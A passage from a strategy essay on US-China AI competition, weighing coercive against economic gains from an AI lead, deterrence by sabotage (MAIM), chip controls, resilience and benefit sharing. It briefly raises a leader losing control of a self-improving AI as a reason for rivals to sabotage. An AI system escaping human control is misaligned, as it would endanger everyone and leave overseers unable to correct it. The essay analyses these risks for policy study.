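A lead of months is closest to the present situation. Suppose AI adds two percentage points a year to the leader's growth, and the follower gets the same boost six months later. The leader ends up about 1% richer relative to the follower. If the boost were ten points, the difference would be about 5%. Either way, the gap then stops widening. The leader's companies make some early sales, though cheaper models take part of the market. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American strategy of betting on the most advanced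 models could already be losing ground this way. Six months is also plenty of time to make discoveries first, and the credit for them lasts longer than an early lead in sales.

A six-month lead in hacking might let the leader break into systems that the follower can't yet protect, but it makes a poor threat. A demand would prompt the target to search its networks, and if the target could hold out for six months, it would have a similar model to search with. The leader would also have to worry about its own networks, because a follower's model can do serious damage without being the best. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had made public but not yet sent to users.

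The UK's AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a chance to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A short lead in hacking may be more useful to the leader for defence than for threatening others.

### A long lead in some fields

A leader three years ahead in software and hacking, but level with its rivals in manufacturing, would have time to plan a campaign of threats. It could shut down a rival's ports for a week, or win a border dispute with better drones, while keeping each demand too small for a threat of nuclear retaliation to be believable. It could put more pressure on countries without nuclear weapons.

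The follower would have leverage too. According to the CFR essay, Nvidia dominates the market for advanced chips but depends on China for critical minerals. If the United States threatened Chinese networks, China might cut off the US chip supply in response. Each side's threats would then reduce what the other could gain, much as their positional gains would partly cancel out.

Greater power also doesn't guarantee obedience. In a LessWrong post, Mateusz recalls that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. A country with a large but not decisive AI lead might be sure of winning a war against its rival but expect heavy losses, or it might negotiate from a stronger position but still need to compromise. The three wars are a hard test, because changing a country's government is about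 the most a state can demand. Smaller demands, such as a fishing agreement, would be easier to win.

Growth from a lead in a few fields is also limited. If AI doubled output per worker in fields that make up a tenth of the economy, total output would rise by about 10%. That is a lot of money, but growth wouldn't keep accelerating while the other nine-tenths of the economy stayed the same.

Which gain is larger depends on the field. A three-year lead in battery design would bring mainly sales, while the same lead in finding software flaws might be worth more as a weapon. The follower can deny much of the coercive gain if it knows where it is behind and protects itself there first. Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr's proposal, suits this scenario best because it assumes uneven progress. The follower would find it hardest to judge its own weaknesses when the leader's best models are secret.

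### A lead that compounds

In the third scenario, AI steadily makes the leader's whole economy grow faster than the follower's. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and the leader's wealth relative to the follower's then rises by 5% a year. After ten years the leader is 63% richer than the follower, and after 20 years it is about 2.7 times as rich, though the follower may be richer than it has ever been. The leader also has more laboratories, and probably more foreign students and more adopters of its standards.

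Defence could still work well for most of that time. If the leader again spends 3% of its income on attack and defence costs half as much, the follower's burden rises from 1.5% of its income to about 4% over the 20 years, which it can afford. The leader makes an enormous positional gain but little coercive gain. The burden becomes impossible only with gaps like the 100-fold ones in RAND's most extreme simulations, and by then the leader could convert its wealth into overwhelming force.

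The country with the best models may not be the one that pulls ahead. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Jeffrey Ding argues that American strategists mistake a marathon to spread AI through the economy for a sprint to artificial general intelligence. Accidents could also change the result, as Jackson argues. Suppose AI adds five points a year to the growth of the first country to adopt it, but accidents cost it two. A more careful country might gain only four points but lose half a point. It would then gain a net 3.5 points a year against three, and could eventually overtake the first.

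The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, also prefers to talk about winning "the AI future" rather than a race. He thinks the United States needs more electricity, a revived manufacturing base and companies that know how to use AI. Otherwise China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

### A sudden jump

A sudden jump would reverse the order in which the gains arrive. Suppose the leader's AI improved so much in a few months that it could paralyse a rival's command networks and find most of its missile submarines. The leader could make demands at once, but economic growth would take longer, because the leader would have to build factories and power stations before most people noticed a difference in their incomes.

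The most valuable demand might be that the rival stop developing AI. If the rival complied, the leader's temporary lead would become a lasting one, and its economy could then pull far ahead without competition. Under the invulnerable-rival test, whatever the leader gained by stopping its rival is coercive, because a rival that could have refused would have kept up. This is true even though much of the later wealth would look like a positional gain.

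The follower would have to rely on the defences it already had. If enough of its nuclear weapons survived, the leader could not safely make the largest demands, and the situation would resemble a longer, uneven lead with higher stakes. If too few survived, the leader could gain almost complete domination.

Mateusz doubts that even an enormous technological gap would be enough. The people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have roughly Stone Age technology, but no modern state has managed to make contact with them without doing morally unacceptable harm. The example is weak evidence about great powers. As Mateusz acknowledges, outsiders have nothing to gain from the island, and a government that expected to rule the world might tolerate much greater harm.

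Sudden jumps in a single field happen. UK AISI said that two April 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking it had seen since it began testing. But those advances were in software, where people can use a discovery without first building a factory. A jump that also exposed submarines would require new sensors and vehicles, which a rival might notice before they were in use.

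### Which gain matters more?

People who think coercive gains matter most can point out that the leader might get them first and use them to take everything else. A hacker can shut down a power grid in an afternoon, while even fast economic growth takes years to open a large gap. A country that has merely fallen behind can copy the leader, but it may never recover if it has lost its army or given up its AI programme under threat.

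*Against racing to AGI* makes a similar distinction. It argues that a race needs a definite goal and that "there is no GDP race." If AI doesn't bring a decisive strategic advantage, losing is much less frightening, because the winner can't dominate the other countries and they may eventually catch up.

But copying works only if it's faster than the leader's progress, and in the third scenario it isn't. Positional gains can also be permanent, for example if the leader claimed most of the solar system's energy. Many coercive gains are reversible, because occupied countries rebel and governments take back concessions when the pressure eases. The argument from irreversibility is convincing about a disarming strike but much less so about ordinary threats.

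The case for expecting positional gains to dominate is that they don't depend on anyone deciding to attack. American companies develop medicines and sell software because it is profitable, regardless of the president's views on China. A coercive gain requires a government to make a threat that its target believes, and usually to risk retaliation. The leader makes at least some positional gain in all four scenarios, while a large coercive gain requires either a long lead that the follower has failed to prepare for or a sudden jump.

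History gives this view some support. An essay in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, disputes the assumption that whichever country builds a powerful AI system will gain enormous long-term influence, because arms races between superpowers haven't worked that way. But positional gains could appear in every scenario and still be too small to matter in most of them. A government might reasonably care more about a 5% chance of subjugation than about the near certainty of being 1% poorer than its rival.

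### Speed, spread and intentions

The two smaller scenarios hardly affect the answer, because neither brings a large gain of either kind. The answer depends mainly on how likely a compounding lead is compared with a sudden jump, and partly on what defences followers build. Suppose, with invented scores, that positional gains exceed coercive ones by 30 points in a compounding lead, and coercive gains exceed positional ones by 40 points in a sudden jump. Positional gains then dominate on average only if a compounding lead is more than a third likelier than a jump. If better defences reduced the coercive margin in a jump from 40 points to 10, positional gains would dominate unless a jump were more than three times as likely as a compounding lead.

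The speed of progress determines whether rivals have time to build defences. If ten years of progress arrive in ten months, they won't, and the leader's factories won't have had time to make it much richer either. Faster progress therefore tends to favour coercive gains at first, even if it later brings faster growth.

Both gains depend partly on how quickly the technology spreads. If open models stay only a few months behind, the leader gains little of either kind. The November chip rule is meant to slow that spread. If it works, it could lengthen the American lead in models, but China would still lead in robots, so the result might be a longer, more uneven lead rather than a compounding one.

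The leader's intentions mainly affect its coercive gains. A government that will never threaten its rival gets only the positional gain, however large its military advantage. But the follower can't rely on a promise never to make threats. Leicht found that American factions were still arguing over what winning would mean and that China seemed undecided too.

The follower can watch what the leader does with its AI, but this is ambiguous evidence of the leader's aims. A leader that sells its best models abroad is probably after economic gains. One that keeps them secret might be preparing an attack, or might only be afraid of misuse. According to the CFR essay, Anthropic restricted early access to Mythos because it worried about cyberattacks. To the Chinese government, that precaution may have looked much like a government keeping a weapon to itself.

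## Can defence alone remove the reason to race or to sabotage?

Even if defence makes threats and force useless, a state will still race for an AI lead if the growth and prestige it expects are enough to justify the race. Good defences also give a state that is behind less to fear from the leader, but it may still mind falling behind enough to sabotage the leader.

### When a safe rival stops the race

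Suppose a state has an even chance of winning an AI lead and spends 25 on trying. On average it gets half the prize, so racing is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 50. In the earlier formula, the prize is the coercive gain that the rival's defences leave, (1 − d)C, plus the positional gain, S.

If C is 60 and S is 40, the prize is worth 100 against an undefended rival, and the state races. If defences remove half of C, the prize falls to 70 and the state still races. It stops racing only if the prize falls below 50, which requires defences to remove more than five-sixths of C. If C is 90 and S is 10, the undefended prize is still 100, but removing a little over half of C is enough to stop the state from racing.

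| Coercive gain (C) | Positional gain (S) | Share of C that defences must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | More than 56% |
| 75 | 25 | More than 67% |
| 60 | 40 | More than 83% |
| 45 | 55 | No defence is enough |

If p is the chance of success and K is the cost of racing, defences deter the state when

d > 1 − (K/p − S)/C

Once S is larger than K/p, the right side is above 1, and even perfect defences fail.

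The result depends heavily on K, the cost of trying. If K were 12.5 instead of 25, the prize would only need to exceed 25, so a positional gain of 40 would justify the race by itself. Governments may well see the cost as low, because private companies pay most of it. MIRI's essay on MAIM suggests that a government might let its companies press ahead with superintelligence because it fears that interfering would hurt its chance of winning.

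The example also assumes that a state loses nothing by staying out. Suppose instead that if it stayed out, its rival would be certain to win and the state would lose 45. The rival's defences are perfect, and the state could gain only 10 from a lead of its own. It still races, because the possible gain and the avoidable loss add up to 55. If its own defences cut the possible loss to 20, the total falls to 30 and it stays out. Both states may therefore need good defences before either stops racing.

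### Would a safe follower still sabotage the leader?

The case for MAIM starts from a state's fear for its survival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a rival's superintelligence endangers a state because the rival might lose control of it or use it as a weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this danger from ordinary military gaps, which they call "costly but bearable."

A leader that could only outgrow its rival economically would seem to be a bearable danger. But Hendrycks and colleagues also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities," which could cover a leader that only wanted to be rich. Their strategy separately covers competitiveness, so they evidently don't expect sabotage to decide every competition.

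A follower might not be able to tell whether a leader wants growth or weapons. The clearest red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A leader might begin one to find new medicines or to design new missiles, and the data centres would look much the same from abroad. A follower that enforced this red line would therefore sabotage peaceful projects as well as military ones.

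Loss of control is a separate reason for sabotage, because it would endanger everyone without benefiting anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if the leader began a recursion, even its allies would be gravely concerned. A follower with excellent missiles and firewalls might still attack to stop the leader from making a fatal mistake.

If we set that danger aside, the follower's choice resembles the leader's. Suppose the follower would lose 70 through coercion and 30 in wealth and rank if the leader succeeded. Sabotage has an even chance of preventing this, and the follower expects to lose 30 from retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the follower's loss from the leader's success would exceed 60. An undefended follower expects to lose 100, so it attacks. If its defences remove more than 57% of the loss from coercion, it doesn't attack. But if it valued the lost wealth and rank at more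 than 60, it would attack however well defended it was.

A government would have to care a great deal about being outgrown to risk war with a nuclear power over it. For decades, China's economy grew much faster than that of the United States, which traded with China and invested there rather than sabotaging its factories. But Americans remained richer throughout, and few expected China to become 100 times richer than the United States. The example suggests that states tolerate ordinary differences in growth, but it is weak evidence about how they would respond to extreme ones.

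### What China might fear

Delaney's essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the case for MAIM into three steps. First, China would have to expect to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence. Second, it would have to act on that expectation and delay American AI by at least six months. Third, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first step a probability of about 70% and each of the others about 60%, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that sabotage or the threat of it would hold back American AI in this way.

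China's defences most directly affect the first step. Delaney doubts this step mainly because even an early superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If better-protected missiles halved the 70% chance of this step, the overall chance would fall to about 13%.

Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or if the country is no longer a great power. American growth alone could cause the second outcome. If the American economy became 100 times larger than China's, China might be safe from attack and still have little influence outside its borders, so better missiles would not remove its fear of losing great-power status.

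Delaney lists reasons why a frightened China might still hold back. It might fear retaliation, or never see a clear moment to act if American progress came in small steps. It might also expect to copy American AI quickly enough to stay close behind. For a country whose nuclear forces are already safe, this last reason may matter more than further spending on defence. But Delaney warns that China might have too little computing power to keep up even if it had the same models. Russia has less hope of competing in AI and so may have more reason to sabotage.

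Large positional gains could also make the leader less dangerous. Delaney suggests that even an America able to crush China might choose not to, because it would have to divert resources from very fast growth and sacrifice profitable trade. A Chinese government that believed this would have less reason to attack, although it would be relying on American self-interest staying the same for decades.

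### Can the threat of sabotage stop a leader that wants growth?

Defences reduce only the coercive gain, C, but sabotage can also deny a state the positional gain because it reduces p, the chance of winning anything at all. A laboratory that can't finish its model gets neither the weapons nor the new medicines. If the prize is worth 100 and racing costs 25, a threat of sabotage that cuts the state's chance of success from 50% to below 25% deters it from racing, whether the prize is conquest or growth.

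Deterring a state from pursuing a larger prize takes a much more effective threat. If the prize were 1,000, the threat would have to cut the chance of success below 2.5%. MIRI's essay makes essentially this objection. One of its seven conditions for deterrence is that the threatened cost must outweigh what the other side could gain. Hendrycks and colleagues describe that gain as permanent dominance, but MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI project without stopping it. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. To make the threat strong enough, a state might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is deterrence by punishment and more likely to lead to war.

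Delaying the leader may be worth more than MIRI suggests when the lead is short. If the leader is six months ahead, a six-month delay lets the follower catch up. The same delay would do little against a leader several years ahead, and nothing if the leader's own sabotage delayed the follower by just as long. MIRI also accepts that a cautious government might give up a race with good average returns if it thought it would probably lose its whole investment.

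Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise another problem with the payoffs. A state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one that continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. The argument is strongest when most of the programme's value lies in winning the race, because the money at risk is then small by comparison.

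Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state determined to race. To protect its project, the state would have to divert money and effort from research. The threats could also steer it away from especially dangerous methods, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn how determined it was. This is a good answer to the claim that threats achieve nothing, but it doesn't show that they would stop a state that expected to become many times richer. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, don't believe a state would race at all costs in the face of such threats.

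Mazarr and colleagues also doubt that anyone could carry out the threat. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to judge when to strike. Worse, the threat gives states a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in any race for superintelligence, states would have poor information and attack early, with or without MAIM. They think inspections and an agreed series of warnings would reduce the danger.

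Mazarr wants to hide and harden AI projects, but Hendrycks and Khoja ask states to avoid protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM works only if the projects stay vulnerable. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should support building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity for them.

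Protecting hospitals and power grids should cause less alarm, since it doesn't help the leader finish its AI. But even civilian defences can look threatening. Patell and Guest cite bomb shelters as a signal that a state is prepared to fight, because shelters would reduce its losses in a war.

### Slowing the leader's growth

A follower might instead try to slow the leader without attacking anything. Sytsma tested two such policies in the RAND model, using the roughly 2,000 runs in which the leader became 100 times richer than the follower. In each run, the follower adopted one of the policies once the leader was five times richer and kept it until year 20.

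Input denial combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the supplies and infrastructure the leader needed to expand. In the model, it slowed improvements in the leader's AI and made extra income less useful for building hardware. Under the other policy, containment in third markets, the follower and its allies used technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, so the leader gained less experience from wide use.

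The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20:

| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Input denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Input denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

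Without an intelligence explosion, input denial weakens several links at once in the loop from income to hardware to better AI. In an intelligence explosion, however, even strong denial lowers λx, the rate at which the technology gap widens by itself, by only 0.06, so a gap growing at 0.25 would still grow at 0.19. Strong denial delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of only 1.3 years in the explosive runs that still reached it.

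The 92.8% figure covers only the runs without an explosion, of which there were about 80. Across all runs, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap about 15% of the time. A follower that ended up 40 times poorer than the leader would also count as a success in the table, though it couldn't afford to match most of the leader's weapons.

Acting earlier helped more than acting forcefully. Strong denial that began well before the five-fold gap prevented the extreme outcome in about a quarter of the explosive runs. But a follower that acts early has less evidence that it needs to act. In the original simulations, about a fifth of leads were on course to disappear without any intervention.

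The test also assumes that the follower can withhold chips, or something else the leader can't do without. A country one-fifth as rich as its rival may control few such things. In the model, the policies cost the follower nothing, but real export controls make its companies lose customers. Containment also hurts third countries. Brazil, for example, would have to give up better or cheaper AI to help solve another country's problem.

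Input denial can deter a state from racing only if the state expects it beforehand. Suppose perfect defences have removed C, S is 60, and racing has an even chance of success and a cost of 25. The expected gain is 30, so the state races. If it expected later controls to reduce S to 45, the expected gain would be 22.5 and it wouldn't race. Unexpected controls imposed after the state has pulled ahead may limit the gap, but they cannot prevent the race.

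### Could withholding supplies start a war?

Input denial may make a rival more likely to attack by taking away its peaceful ways of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Their argument concerns sabotage and theft, but it also applies to denying chips. Delaney gives China's belief that it can follow close behind as one reason to expect Chinese restraint. American chip controls that destroyed this belief might protect the American lead but also increase the danger of attack.

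The best-known precedent is the American oil embargo on Japan in the summer of 1941. Japan imported most of its oil from the United States, and its leaders knew that without it their navy would grow weaker each month. They attacked Pearl Harbor in December. The embargo gave Japan a reason to fight soon, although the conflict already existed, since the embargo was a response to Japanese conquests.

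Losing access to the latest chips is less disabling than losing oil, because a country can still run older chips and usually make some of its own, whereas a navy without oil stops moving. China has lived with American chip controls for years without going to war over them. The risk of war would be greater if the controls became much more effective just as a lead was becoming permanent. A state that expects to become much weaker has a reason to fight early, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later (the commitment problem).

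The risk also exists when the follower withholds supplies. A leader with far stronger armed forces might seize a mine or threaten the government that controls it. So a follower that tries to limit S in this way still needs defences to limit C.

### Keeping more of the benefit

Resilience can also increase a country's own gains from AI, so defence can indirectly reduce the leader's positional advantage. Jackson expects AI to cause frequent accidents because companies are adding it to systems that are already complicated and closely connected. He draws on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argued that some failures in such systems are inevitable whatever safety devices people install. A country's net benefit from AI, after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, is what matters in the long run.

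Jackson illustrates this with a hypothetical example of a country that wins the race to advanced AI and a runner-up that gets the technology later but has 5% lower costs. To see how this works with invented numbers, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 95. The winner gains 5 a year, while the runner-up, whose costs are 90.25, gains 9.75. If the runner-up starts five years late, its total gain overtakes the winner's a little over ten years after the winner began.

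If the winner's costs were 102, it would lose 2 a year and the runner-up, with costs of 96.9, would gain 3.1, so coming first would be a disadvantage.

The argument is much weaker if AI's benefits are far larger than its costs. If the winner's costs were only 20, it would keep 80 a year, and the runner-up, with costs of 19, would keep 81. The runner-up would need about 400 years to make up for its late start. A 5% saving decides the contest only when accident costs are nearly as large as AI's benefits. Jackson does say that resilience matters more as the risks grow, and a country can't know in advance how large they will be.

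The runner-up can also learn from the winner's accidents, and it may avoid much of the debt from a race in which American investment alone has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But in Jackson's worst scenarios, one country's AI keeps causing harm in others, so even countries that use little AI need protection.

The measures overlap heavily with defence against a rival. Jackson wants electricity companies and other operators to stay able to operate without AI, limit what AI agents can do, and improve their cybersecurity. A power company that can switch to manual control can recover from either a faulty AI agent or a foreign attack. The same money can therefore protect the follower from coercion and help it catch up, which makes resilience a safer investment than something useful only in a war.

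Resilience costs money, though. Maintaining an older system beside an automated one is a yearly expense, and a country that restricted its AI too tightly would lose more in growth than it saved in accidents. The leader can also buy resilience, and can better afford it. Jackson found that the main American and Chinese AI plans both discuss risks but don't treat managing them well as a source of national advantage. Until that changes, a country that does treat it as one could gain on the United States and China.

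### Promises of restraint

Restraint by the leader could reduce the follower's fear, and so its reason to sabotage, even where the follower's own defences are weak. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. They contrast ruling as a tyrant with simply using AI to outgrow and out-innovate other countries, so the leader would keep its positional gain. Restraint therefore does not remove the attraction of racing for wealth.

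The promise doesn't have to be completely convincing. A rival may be unsure whether AI could bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States would get it, and whether the United States would then use it to destroy other governments. If the rival gives each step an even chance, it puts the overall danger at one in eight. A promise that halved the last probability would reduce the danger to one in sixteen, which might be enough to make war look like the worse risk.

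Making a large sacrifice to reassure a rival won't necessarily work, because an aggressive leader would gladly do the same if that gained it enough time to become dominant. Public promises may not work either, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking one to a foreign rival, and an overwhelmingly powerful country could ignore foreign criticism. Even a sincere president could change after gaining so much power.

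Patell and Guest therefore look for promises that would harm the leader only if it broke them. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But this would deter an attack only if the chips were worth more to the United States than what it would gain by attacking, and it might try to recover them by force. It would also give the host power over part of its economy, which Patell and Guest think it is very unlikely to accept today.

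Less drastic measures include giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow. Patell and Guest think several weak measures together might be enough. But some could backfire. For example, rivals might infer from new rules for secret AI weapons that such weapons were on the way.

Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, which combines restraint with defences, would also leave the positional gain intact. So would the RAND proposal from Frelinger and Mueller, which aims to deter a war over AI without disrupting American progress.

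### Sharing the prize

Sharing the benefits of AI acts directly on the gap between winning and losing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that must decide whether to deploy a powerful AI before their rival does. Let V be the value of the AI if it works safely, π the chance that it does, I the cost of deploying it, and f the share of its value that goes to the state that comes second. Each state wants to deploy first if

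V > I/((1 − 2f)π)

With I at 25 and π at 0.5, a state that gets nothing for coming second deploys once V is above 50, as in the race at the start of this calculation. The threshold rises to 100 if second place brings 25% of the value, and to 250 if it brings 40%. At 50%, neither state has any reason to go first.

The damage from an AI disaster doesn't appear in the condition, because both states would suffer it whichever of them deployed the AI. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of damage to each state, V is also 100, and second place brings nothing. Going first gives a state an average result of −25. Letting the rival go first gives it −50, because it bears the same risk with no chance of gaining V. The state therefore deploys an AI that it expects to do it more harm than good. If second place brought 40% of the value, going first would average −45 and waiting would average −30, so the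 state would wait.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that one of the two states will deploy the AI anyway. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan also assumes that the winner would take away the loser's sovereignty, so second place is worth almost nothing. A follower with good defences would keep its sovereignty and so have less reason to hurry.

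Some benefits are easier to share than others. A leader can publish a cure for a disease and still have the cure, and a very rich leader can give away money with little sacrifice. If the leader were 100 times richer than the follower, 1% of its income would double the follower's. But the two countries can't agree to both be first to cure the disease, so a government that mainly wanted prestige might race even if it were promised an equal share of the money.

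The follower also has to believe that it will get its share. A windfall clause, an agreement to divide future profits, has the same commitment problem. Inspections can show whether the leader is hiding a project, but they can't force it to pay. Tan warns that inspections might also set off a last-minute sprint if one state learned that the other had nearly finished, and therefore suggests combining them with sharing. MIRI similarly recommends research on offering credible benefits alongside threats.

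The leader may worry that its rival will spend the money on weapons. In the earlier example, a follower 100 times poorer than the leader would have needed 150% of its income to defend itself. If the leader gave it a tenth of its own income, the leader would be only about eight times richer, and the follower could defend itself with about 12% of its new income. A leader with no plans to coerce anyone would lose little by this, and its rival would have less reason to sabotage it. A leader that wanted to keep the option of coercion would refuse, so the follower could treat a refusal as some evidence of that intention.
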